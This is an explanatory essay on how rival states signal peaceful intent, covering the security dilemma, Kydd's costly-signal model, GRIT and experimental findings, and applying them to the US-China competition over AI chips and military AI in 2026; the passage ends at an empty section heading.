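# Reassurance Between AI Rivals: Costly Signals and Graduated Reciprocal Tension Reduction

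## Why do states that want only security race each other, and what is reassurance?

In international relations, reassurance is a state's attempt to convince a rival that it does not intend to attack or dominate it. States attempt it because even two governments content with the status quo can arm against each other for decades. Neither can be sure what the other wants, so each has to plan for the possibility that the other is hostile. Scholars developed the theory for navies, armies and nuclear missiles. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence and face the same difficulty in showing that their aims are limited.

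### The security dilemma

John Herz, a political scientist, and Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, arrived at the central idea separately around 1950. Herz named it the security dilemma. In his version, groups with no common authority above them fear attack, gather power to protect themselves, and so frighten their neighbours into doing the same. Butterfield put more weight on psychology. His "irreducible dilemma", as Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, is that leaders cannot enter into the fear they cause in others. They know their own intentions are peaceful and find it hard to believe that anybody honestly doubts it. Butterfield thought leaders had no prospect of overcoming this, but Herz, as Nicholas Wheeler recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, thought adversaries could come to see the fear behind each other's hostile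 behaviour. A policy of reassurance depends on that being possible.

Jervis (1978) gives the standard statement of the problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, where he argues that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states have few measures of that kind.

Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. The Germans knew that their colonies and merchant ships would be hostages in a quarrel with England. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward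 VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Each country's fleet gave the other a reason to enlarge its own. Jervis calls the British view half correct. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British tended to overlook that their own navy was also an instrument of coercion, whatever they intended. The rivalry was therefore not a pure case of two states that wanted only security, and few real cases are.

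A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis also reproduces, applies this reasoning to a possible railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one as well. If only Britain built, it would gain an advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

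### Two kinds of state

The severity of the dilemma depends on which outcome each side likes best. A *security-seeking state* prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint. Its preferences match those in the Stag Hunt, one of two games Jervis uses, in which hunters get the meal they like best if they all cooperate. An *expansionist state* would rather exploit a rival's restraint, which matches the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates.

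| Outcome | Security-seeking state (Stag Hunt) | Expansionist state (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Best | Second |
| It arms, the rival holds back | Second | Best |
| Both arm | Third | Third |
| It holds back, the rival arms | Worst | Worst |

The bottom two rows are the same for both kinds of state. If its rival arms, either kind would rather arm too, so a state learns little about a rival's aims from seeing it arm. In a single round, the expansionist state arms whatever it expects its rival to do, while the security-seeking state arms only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to arm.

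Some invented numbers show how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. Suppose a security-seeking state values the four outcomes, from best to worst, at 4, 3, 2 and 0, and let *p* be the probability that its rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better only when *p* is above two thirds. If the worst outcome is worth −7 instead of 0, the state must be more than 90 per cent sure, because it is more vulnerable, even though it wants the same things as before. This illustrates Jervis's claim that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. He contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait for an adversary to make its intentions clear, with Austria, which was surrounded by strong powers and might have been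 in grave danger by then.

The rival may want only security and still arm, because it doubts the first state's intentions in turn. A state can therefore be fairly sure of its rival's good intentions without being fairly sure that the rival will hold back.

Booth and Wheeler give two reasons why a government can never be certain of another state's intentions. First, leaders cannot get fully into the minds of their counterparts, who also keep secrets and sometimes deceive. Second, observers cannot tell from a weapon alone what it is for. The administration of George W. Bush presented its missile defences as protection against limited attacks from countries such as Iran and North Korea, while critics abroad pointed out that such defences would also help a country planning to strike first. Jervis adds that even leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors.

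A state in the example above needs to be two-thirds or 90 per cent sure, not certain, before it will hold back. Reassurance succeeds if it raises the rival's confidence above that threshold. Some theorists conclude that a state must always assume the worst, but this is true only when the threshold is so high that no evidence could raise confidence that far.

### Spiral and deterrence

Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), sets out two rival accounts of how such conflicts turn dangerous. In the *spiral model*, the main danger is fear. One state arms to protect itself, the other takes this as proof of hostility and arms in reply, and the first takes that response as confirmation of its suspicions. The remedy is to calm the other side through restraint and concessions. In the *deterrence model*, the main danger is an aggressor that believes its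 opponents are weak or unwilling to fight. Concessions encourage it to ask for more, so the remedy is to arm and stand firm.

A frightened state and an aggressor call for opposite policies. Firmness towards a frightened state worsens the spiral, while concessions help an aggressor achieve its aims. A government has to choose between firmness and concessions before it knows which kind of rival it faces, often on evidence that fits both.

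A spiral can start even when nobody is stupid or paranoid. Charles Glaser argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation. But spirals speed up when states fail to imagine that a rival might be afraid of them. When the United States Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that it was aimed solely at armed aggression. He suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the alliance could only be evidence of guilt, even if the Soviet Union was simply afraid.

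The opposite error has a more famous example, British policy toward Hitler in the 1930s. British leaders had concluded from the First World War that needless suspicion causes wars, and they were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. In Jervis's view, their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order, but Hitler's Germany did not, and the policy "helped destroy Europe". Anyone who proposes reassurance has to explain how it would avoid the same mistake.

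### Words and costly acts

The easiest way for a state to reassure a rival is to say it means no harm. Such a statement is *cheap talk* because it requires no sacrifice, so an expansionist state could make it as easily as a security-seeking one. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to stress how much it would gain from doing so and to play down what it would gain by cheating. That advice would serve a dishonest state as well as a peaceful one.

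A *costly signal* is an action that reveals intent because a state with other intentions would find it too expensive or risky to take. The action must be harder on a state that is pretending than on one that is sincere. A lavish state visit fails this test because an aggressor would happily pay for one to put its victim off guard. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also assured President Kennedy that the Soviet leaders were of sound mind and knew they could not launch a successful attack on the United States. Anyone could have written that assurance, but giving up the missiles was better evidence of intent because a state bent on using them would have wanted to keep them.

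States can also use costly signals to show *resolve*, which means convincing a rival that they will fight if pushed, whereas reassurance means convincing it that they will not attack if left alone. A bluffer who would back down may fake resolve, and an expansionist who would strike may fake peaceful intent. Moving troops to a border may prove resolve but ruin any attempt at reassurance, and pulling them back may look peaceful to one observer and weak to another. A state facing an uncertain rival often wants to send both messages at once.

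### Why AI makes this harder

*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Building one takes a great deal of *compute*, the specialised chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. A model that writes commercial software can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so it is even harder than usual to tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with visible facilities, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply intertwined and often functionally identical. Checking a promise about military AI would therefore mean looking into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

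Private companies with their own customers and competitors build most frontier models, so a government that promises restraint has to make those companies keep the promise. A rival state may also mistake a company's product launch for state policy.

The size of the possible prize also matters. Some people expect *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, to give its first owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. That would make the bottom row of the table above close to fatal, so the confidence a state needs before holding back would move closer to certainty.

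There are good reasons to doubt it. James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) points out that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might fail. But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, also writing with Kreps and colleagues, warns that the mere fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack. His ways to avert one include reassurance, defending the likely targets and threatening retaliation.

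### The United States and China in late 2026

American policy relies heavily on *chip export controls*, rules on which AI chips companies may sell abroad and to whom. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the aim was to protect national security by closing a loophole in the existing restrictions.

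Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments had already agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to alert each other to serious incidents, though Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

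The United States is ahead, but measures of its lead differ. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He also said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the second-tier chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own.

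These facts fit both of Jervis's models. In the spiral model, Washington restricts chips to protect itself, Beijing sees an attempt to hold it down and builds an independent industry, and Washington then has more to fear. In the deterrence model, the controls keep a dangerous tool from a rival that would misuse it; Bessent called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. China's chip programme does not show which model is right, because China would have commercial reasons to want its own chips in any case. The Shenzhen pledge does not show it either, because a security-seeking state or an aggressive one could have made it, and it will remain close to cheap talk until each side can check what the other's weapons do.

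### One revealing step, or a ladder of small ones

A security-seeking state might escape this race in two ways. It could reveal its motives with a single *separating step*, a first move that security-seeking states are willing to make and expansionist states are not. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has built a formal model of when such a step exists. Or it could proceed gradually. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state announce a modest unilateral step, carry it out, invite the rival to reciprocate, and take larger steps as the rival does so. He called this *Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction*, or GRIT.

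Jervis saw the appeal of breaking one large bargain between two states into many small ones. Each state can watch what the other does before risking more, and a single betrayal does little harm. But an expansionist state can also take small steps without giving up much, and may take several just to look harmless. A step large enough to rule out this deception is also large enough to hurt the state that takes it if it has misjudged its rival.

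## What makes a peaceful step believable?

Andrew Kydd set out his model of the separating step in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He found that security-seeking states can reassure each other as long as they are more willing than expansionist states to take risks for mutual cooperation. He also used the model to work out how large the step has to be.

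### Kydd's two-round game

Two states interact over two rounds, and in each they choose simultaneously whether to hold back or arm. After the first round, each sees what the other did and revises its opinion of the other. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by *a*, which measures how much is at stake early on. Kydd gives the example of a trade treaty followed by a security treaty. If *a* is 0.2, the trade treaty matters a fifth as much as the security treaty.

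Each state knows its own aims but not its rival's. *Trust*, written *t*, is the probability it assigns to the rival being security-seeking, and for simplicity both states start with the same *t*. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the game these second-round payoffs:

| Outcome | Security-seeking state | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
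| It arms, the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back, the rival arms | −1 | −1 |

As before, the two kinds differ only in how they would treat a rival that holds back, and Kydd's whole argument depends on that difference.

If the states met only once, a security-seeking state that expected other security-seekers to hold back would get 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, by holding back, and *t* by arming, so holding back is the better choice when *t* is at least one half. The threshold was two thirds in the earlier example because the payoffs were different. States with that much trust can cooperate without a signal. Below one half, two peaceful states would both arm, so a signal could help.

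### How large the step has to be

Suppose everyone expects security-seeking states to hold back from arming in the first round and expansionist states to arm. A security-seeking state will then hold back in the second round if both states held back in the first, and arm otherwise. These expectations are stable only if neither kind of state would do better by acting like the other.

Take the expansionist state first, and suppose it pretends to be peaceful by holding back in the first round.

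- If the rival is security-seeking, the pretender gets *a* when it could have had 2*a* by arming. Pretending costs it *a*.
- If the rival is expansionist, the pretender gets −*a* when it could have had 0. Pretending again costs it *a*.
- In the second round it can exploit a security-seeking rival for 2, which happens with probability *t*. An expansionist state that armed at the start gets nothing in this round, so the average reward for pretending is 2*t*.
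- Pretending does not pay if the cost is at least as large as the reward: *a* ≥ 2*t*.

Now take the security-seeking state, which must decide whether to risk an honest first step.

- If the rival is also security-seeking, holding back earns 2*a*, while arming would have earned *a*. The step gains it *a*.
- If the rival is expansionist, holding back earns −*a*, while arming would have earned 0. The step costs it *a*.
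- The average cost of the step is therefore (1 − *t*)*a* − *ta*, or (1 − 2*t*)*a*.
- In the second round it gets 2 from mutual restraint if the rival is security-seeking, so the average reward is 2*t*.
- The step is worth taking if (1 − 2*t*)*a* ≤ 2*t*, which means *a* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

A first step therefore separates the two kinds of state when *a* lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). If trust is above zero and below one half, 1 − 2*t* is between zero and one, so the upper limit is higher than the lower one. This is the basis for Kydd's claim, which Yoder and Haynes quote, that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

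The window is always there, but it gets narrow very quickly:

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest separating step | Largest separating step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Its width is 4*t*²/(1 − 2*t*), which is roughly proportional to *t*² when trust is low. Halving trust from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the width from 0.27 to 0.05.

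A peaceful state and an expansionist one would value a first step differently only if the rival were security-seeking. The peaceful state would then be glad it held back, while the expansionist state would have missed a chance to take advantage. When trust is low, both expect the rival to be an aggressor, which would hurt them equally, so they value the step almost the same.

Low trust also makes the necessary step smaller. An expansionist state that expects to find a victim only one time in ten will not give up much in the first round for the chance to exploit one, so its refusal to make even a modest sacrifice reveals its aims. That is encouraging for frightened states, but at *t* = 0.1 the step must be worth between a fifth and a quarter of everything at stake later, and the rival must value it the same way. The model assumes that both sides know these values, but no government can measure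 the worth of a fleet or a buffer zone that precisely.

### Steps that are too small or too large

The next table shows what each kind of state would expect to earn over both rounds at *t* = 0.2 if its rival treated holding back as proof of peaceful aims.

| First-round stakes (*a*) | Security-seeking: holds back | Security-seeking: arms | Expansionist: holds back | Expansionist: arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
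| 0.2 (below the window) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 (inside it) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 (above it) | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When trust is 0.5, both types of state do best by acting honestly, but when it is 0.2, an expansionist state does much better by pretending to seek only security. If every expansionist state pretended, though, holding back would carry no information. Trust would stay at 0.2, security-seeking states would arm in the second round, and the pretenders would gain nothing. So expansionist states pretend only some of the time. Security-seeking states respond to a friendly first move with restraint only some of the time, and a few of them are exploited when the stakes are high.

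At 1.0, an expansionist state would never take the step to appear peaceful, so taking it would be very strong evidence of peaceful intent. But a security-seeking state would also rather arm, so no state takes the step. Both kinds arm in both rounds, and two security-seeking states end up in a rivalry that neither wanted.

A different danger arises when trust is one half or more and the first round is unimportant. Every state cooperates in the first round, but in the second, security-seeking states continue to cooperate while expansionist states strike. Easy early cooperation between states on good terms therefore gives little evidence about what either will do later.

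The model also has an outcome in which everyone arms in both rounds because everyone expects it, whatever the stakes. Kydd sets this aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better. The window therefore shows when reassurance can work but doesn't guarantee that it will, and students who played this game for money cooperated far less often than Kydd's theory predicts. In richer models, reassurance can also distinguish ordinary governments from hostile ones less clearly. In the model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), when reassurance requires a moderate sacrifice, ordinary governments offer it only some of the time, after receiving alarming private information, and hostile ones imitate them just often enough to keep the other side barely persuaded.

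### Four kinds of cost

The first step in Kydd's game is a gamble, since it hurts a security-seeking state only if the rival arms. States can also make a signal costly in other ways. James Fearon distinguished two of them in 1997, *sunk costs* and *tied hands*. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these categories differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on the state's later actions. Combining these two distinctions gives four types of signal, and Quek named the other two *installment costs* and *reducible costs*.

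| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the bill depend on keeping its word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the signal | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Installment | Later | No | Running that base year after year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Vowing in public to defend the ally |
| Reducible | At the time of the signal | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters before a possible war |

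Most of these examples come from the study of threats, where the sender wants to prove it will fight. When the United States spends money on a base in an ally's territory, that money is gone whether or not it ever defends the ally, and a government that did not care about the ally would be less likely to spend it. Quek estimates that running one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. These yearly payments are weaker evidence than money already spent, because the government might stop making them. It may also have to bind itself, for instance with a public commitment, before anyone believes the payments will continue.

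A public vow is believable because of *audience costs*, the political or reputational damage a leader suffers for breaking it. A leader who intends to keep the vow loses nothing by making it.

Reducible costs are less obvious. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy started a civil defence programme and made plans for fallout shelters. These would have done little to help American troops win, but they would have made a war less terrible for Americans at home, which made Kennedy's threat to fight easier to believe. In the Cuban crisis a year later, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

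A state that wanted to look peaceful could reverse this logic by converting a tank factory to make tractors, an expense it would recover only if it stayed at peace. It could also host foreign inspectors every year, which would be an installment cost. Few real signals are purely one type, and Fearon himself thought hardly any were pure examples of sinking costs. Mobilising troops, the usual textbook case, costs money immediately, but it also improves the chance of victory and makes backing down embarrassing.

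### Too cheap or too dangerous

*Offensive realists* think that great powers must compete for power because no authority exists above states. They doubt that useful signals of peaceful intent exist. Yoder and Haynes call this objection a "Goldilocks problem". In this view, an insecure state can't safely take a step large enough to be informative. If a state is secure enough to take that step, it could do so even if it were expansionist, so the step doesn't show that its intentions are peaceful.

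The strength of this objection depends partly on military technology. Scholars more hopeful about cooperation had argued that reassurance is easiest when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defence has the advantage. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage does not help, because expansionist states would then buy defensive weapons too, and a peaceful state would have to make much larger concessions to stand out. In his view, a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only under narrow conditions, when the two kinds of weapon can be told apart and neither has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race and Khrushchev's troop cuts.

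In a 2015 policy brief for the journal International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Sebastian Rosato rejects each of the steps that might reveal peaceful aims. He argues that great powers rarely cut their arms by much, because cuts leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. They cannot prove anything by buying defensive weapons, because their many missions require a mix of offensive and defensive weapons, and delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not even agree on which weapons were defensive. Joining an institution proves little if, like the League of Nations, it cannot punish members who break the rules. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors. Rosato's most far-reaching point is that the same leaders may also change their minds, so even perfect knowledge of a rival's aims today would not show what it will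 want later.

Rosato has not softened his position since. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he finds that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, similarly concludes in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) that states have to compete because no higher authority can protect them.

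### Kydd's and Glaser's reply

Kydd accepts the offensive realists' point that a dangerous step frightens peaceful states, but argues that it deters expansionist states more, because they face the same danger and also give up a chance to exploit the rival. There must therefore be some level of stakes that peaceful states will accept but expansionist states will not. A rational government that sees a rival take such a step cannot go on assuming the worst. A formal model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay supports the pessimists, but the states in it can only talk, so, as Yoder and Haynes point out, its result does not apply to Kydd's argument about costly steps.

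Charles Glaser answers the objection by pointing out that arming is risky too, because it can set off a spiral. If the rival might be peaceful, cooperation can be the safer gamble. Glaser's example, in the Foreign Affairs essay *Fear Factor* (2024), is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union essentially gave up missile defences that would have threatened each other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. This left each open to the other's missiles, but it avoided an arms race that might have tempted one of them to attack in a crisis. Glaser, Kydd and two other scholars also answered Rosato directly in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

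Kydd and Glaser have the better logical argument. If peaceful and expansionist states differ as the payoff table assumes, at least one possible signal must be neither worthless nor suicidal. But Montgomery's objection is mainly about which steps a state has available, and a proof that some suitable value of *a* exists does not answer it. Governments choose from a limited set of steps, such as scrapping a class of ships or leaving a province, and at *t* = 0.1 there may be none with a value of *a* between 0.20 and 0.25. This objection becomes stronger the more frightened the two states are.

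Rosato's point about future leaders still partly holds, because the model assumes that states keep the same aims through both rounds. The argument is strong where one betrayal would be ruinous and fairly weak elsewhere. With Kydd's payoffs, a state that has seen a separating step would still be better off choosing restraint in the second round unless it thought its rival had more likely than not changed. It would take a smaller risk in the first round, though, because it would expect less from the second. In the earlier example, where restraint required 90 per cent confidence, a chance of change just over one in ten would make arming the better choice.

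### Why it is easier to look tough

Most scholars accept that a state can convince an opponent that it will fight, but they disagree much more about whether it can convince an opponent that it will not attack. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) asks why the same methods should not work equally well for both purposes. Part of his answer is that a peaceful state loses more by being honest than a determined one does.

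A government that intends to fight loses nothing by tying its hands with the most public vow it can make, since it will keep the vow and never face the penalty for breaking it. Sending troops to the disputed border costs money, but the troops are also useful in the war the government is prepared to fight, so it gets much more for that money than a bluffer would.

A peaceful state has few ways to show restraint without weakening itself. States usually do it by cutting forces, passing up easy expansion, signing arms control agreements or doing without offensive weapons even when they are the most efficient. All of these can leave a peaceful state weaker against third countries as well as the rival it wants to reassure. A public promise is not an easy substitute. Voters who dislike the rival may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to it, and a general commitment to pacifism would restrict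 the state in its dealings with everyone else. Peaceful states therefore tend to choose small gestures, which an expansionist state can copy with little sacrifice.

Tough signals also predict a rising state's later behaviour better than peaceful ones do. A rising state that is willing to fight today will probably be more willing when it is stronger, but one that behaves well today may only be waiting until it is stronger.

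Yoder's remaining reason is that observers often cannot tell which goals motivate a state's behaviour. China may be making its claims in the South China Sea to gain natural resources, regional military power or control over shipping, or to satisfy national feeling. The United States would care a great deal about some of these motives and very little about others. A state with wide ambitions can always claim a harmless motive, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its early aggression as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. In a contest of resolve, by contrast, a state benefits from being candid about its priorities. The United States acknowledged in the 1960s that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

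The same ambiguity can make a state look more hostile than it is. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled repeatedly with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to it than to Britain. Once the United States was strong enough to settle those disputes in its own favour, the two countries turned out to have largely compatible aims in the rest of the world. A British official who judged American aims by the earlier quarrels would have thought them more hostile than they were.

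## Do people change their minds when a rival makes a costly gesture?

Kydd's separating step works only if it changes the observing state's opinion of the state that took it. His model assumes that governments revise their opinions rationally. Political scientists and psychologists have since studied how people, mostly students and members of the public, respond to costly gestures. The gestures do change their opinions, but by less than the model predicts, and the most suspicious people tend to change theirs least.

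### Kydd's game, played for money

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, to play Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University. In each of 18 sessions they played it between 24 and 43 times, which gave 8,046 observations. For each game, a computer paired the players at random and assigned each a type, either security-seeking or expansionist. Both players knew the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes were set at six levels between 0.2 and 2 times those of the second round, in which a player could earn up to a dollar. To measure beliefs, the experiment asked players after the first move to guess each other's type and say how sure they were, and paid 50 cents for a correct guess.

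The payoffs have the same structure as Kydd's, so his formula applies. When trust is one third, it gives a range of 0.67 to 2 for a separating step. Two of the tested values, 0.8 and 1, fall within that range.

Players responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted. Expansionist players held back much less often when the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while security-seeking players held back at about the same rate until the stakes passed 0.6. Restraint was therefore better evidence that a player was security-seeking when the stakes were higher. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the peaceful first moves at the lowest stakes, which is little better than chance, and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also reported a larger rise in trust after a costlier step. Pairs of security-seeking players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes,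 as Kydd's theory predicts.

Players still cooperated far less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that two security-seeking players will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate for such pairs was just over 40 per cent, at stakes of 0.6. With trust at two thirds, the rate peaked at 54 per cent, although players that trusting should have cooperated even without an informative signal.

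Low trust reduced cooperation more. When the chance of a security-seeking partner was one third, pairs of security-seeking players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. Yoder and Haynes take this as evidence against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust does not matter, though they accept that his model has a narrower window when trust is low. They first ran trials only at one-third trust, and added the two higher levels because cooperation was far below the predicted level. They did not test trust levels of 0.1 or 0.05, where the window almost closes and where some real rivals may be.

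The players' beliefs help to explain the shortfall. In conditions where a rational security-seeking player would have held back in the first round, 43.4 per cent armed. With trust at two thirds and stakes of 0.6, arming earned 65 cents on average, while holding back earned 91. Fear of losing money may explain some of the arming, but the players who armed were also worse at judging their partners. After seeing a partner hold back, they raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among players who had held back themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had held back.

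Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people reason as offensive realists say states must, and that they do so because of temperament rather than the logic of the situation. Even these players became noticeably more trusting, so "worst case" is too strong a description of them. But a modest rise in trust may not be enough. It would take a player from one third to about 0.52, barely above the one-half threshold at which restraint becomes the better choice in this game, and the partner has to cross that threshold too.

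### The same offer from a different author

Unlike the students, real rivals have a long history with each other. In 1986 the psychologist Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked passers-by about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and then make further cuts. The terms were always the same, but the interviewers attributed the plan to different people. When they named President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The share was 80 per cent when they named a group of unknown strategy analysts, and 44 per cent when they named the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

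Lee Ross, a member of the team, discussed the result in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). *Reactive devaluation* means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who cite a later experiment in which Israeli Jews rated a peace plan that their own government had written. They liked the plan less when the researchers told them that it came from the Palestinians.

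Some devaluation is sensible. A passer-by who knows little about missiles can reasonably suppose that Gorbachev would not propose a plan that hurt the Soviet Union. But Ross and his colleagues also found the effect where that explanation is weaker. They showed two possible compromises to Stanford students who were campaigning for the university to sell its investments in companies that did business in South Africa. Students tended to rate whichever plan they thought the university was about to adopt as the smaller concession. They could judge both plans for themselves, so the offer itself seems to have made a plan less attractive.

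These studies measured whether people liked a proposal, not whether they thought better of its author. Gorbachev's plan would also have required the United States to disarm. When a rival has already acted alone and asked for nothing at the time, a suspicious observer has less to object to but can still look for a hidden motive.

### When every concession confirms the worst

Ole Holsti, a political scientist, described an extreme case in *The Belief System and National Images* (1962). He coded thousands of judgements about the Soviet Union in the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Dulles sometimes thought Soviet behaviour had become less hostile, but he tended to think so when he also thought the Soviet Union was weak or its policies were failing. His low opinion of its character hardly changed. Holsti called this the *inherent bad faith*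 model. Someone who holds it takes hostile acts as proof of hostility and friendly acts as tricks or signs of weakness.

In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles answered that the men might be put to work making atomic bombs, and that he would rather have them standing guard. He had some reason to worry, since Khrushchev did want to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on troops. But his response still fits the bad-faith model, because he would hardly have been reassured if the Soviet army had stayed the same size.

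The bad-faith model differs from ordinary distrust in how an observer responds to evidence. Suppose a distrustful observer puts the chance that a rival is security-seeking at 0.1, then sees a step that a security-seeking state is six times as likely to take as an expansionist one. By Bayes' rule, that estimate should rise to 0.4, and a second, independent step of the same kind should raise it to 0.8. An observer who holds the bad-faith model thinks both kinds of state are equally likely to take the step, so their estimate stays at 0.1 however many steps follow. Repeated steps can win over the first observer, but winning over the second would require an act that they cannot explain as weakness or deceit.

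Holsti studied only one man, Dulles, and relied on his public statements, which politicians also write for allies and voters. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) looked for a similar pattern among ordinary Americans. They ran two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people who had needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their view of Iran after a costly signal, so the signals drove Americans' opinions further apart.

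Different starting points alone would not make the trusting person move further. In the example above, the observer who starts at 0.6 and the one who starts at 0.1 both gain 0.3. For the trusting person to gain more, the two must disagree about how much the step proves. Kertzer and his co-authors attribute this disagreement to motivated scepticism, which means examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. The agreement was also among the most partisan issues in American politics at the time, so some respondents may have been judging President Obama as much as Iran. A less familiar concession might divide people less.

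In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek surveyed people in China and the United States to test a version of Herz's hope that adversaries could learn to see each other's fear. Respondents in both countries showed the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma, and it was more common in China. Considering the other side's point of view changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. Someone who imagines a rival's perspective may conclude that the rival is frightened, or that it is preparing to act.

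### What a broken promise costs

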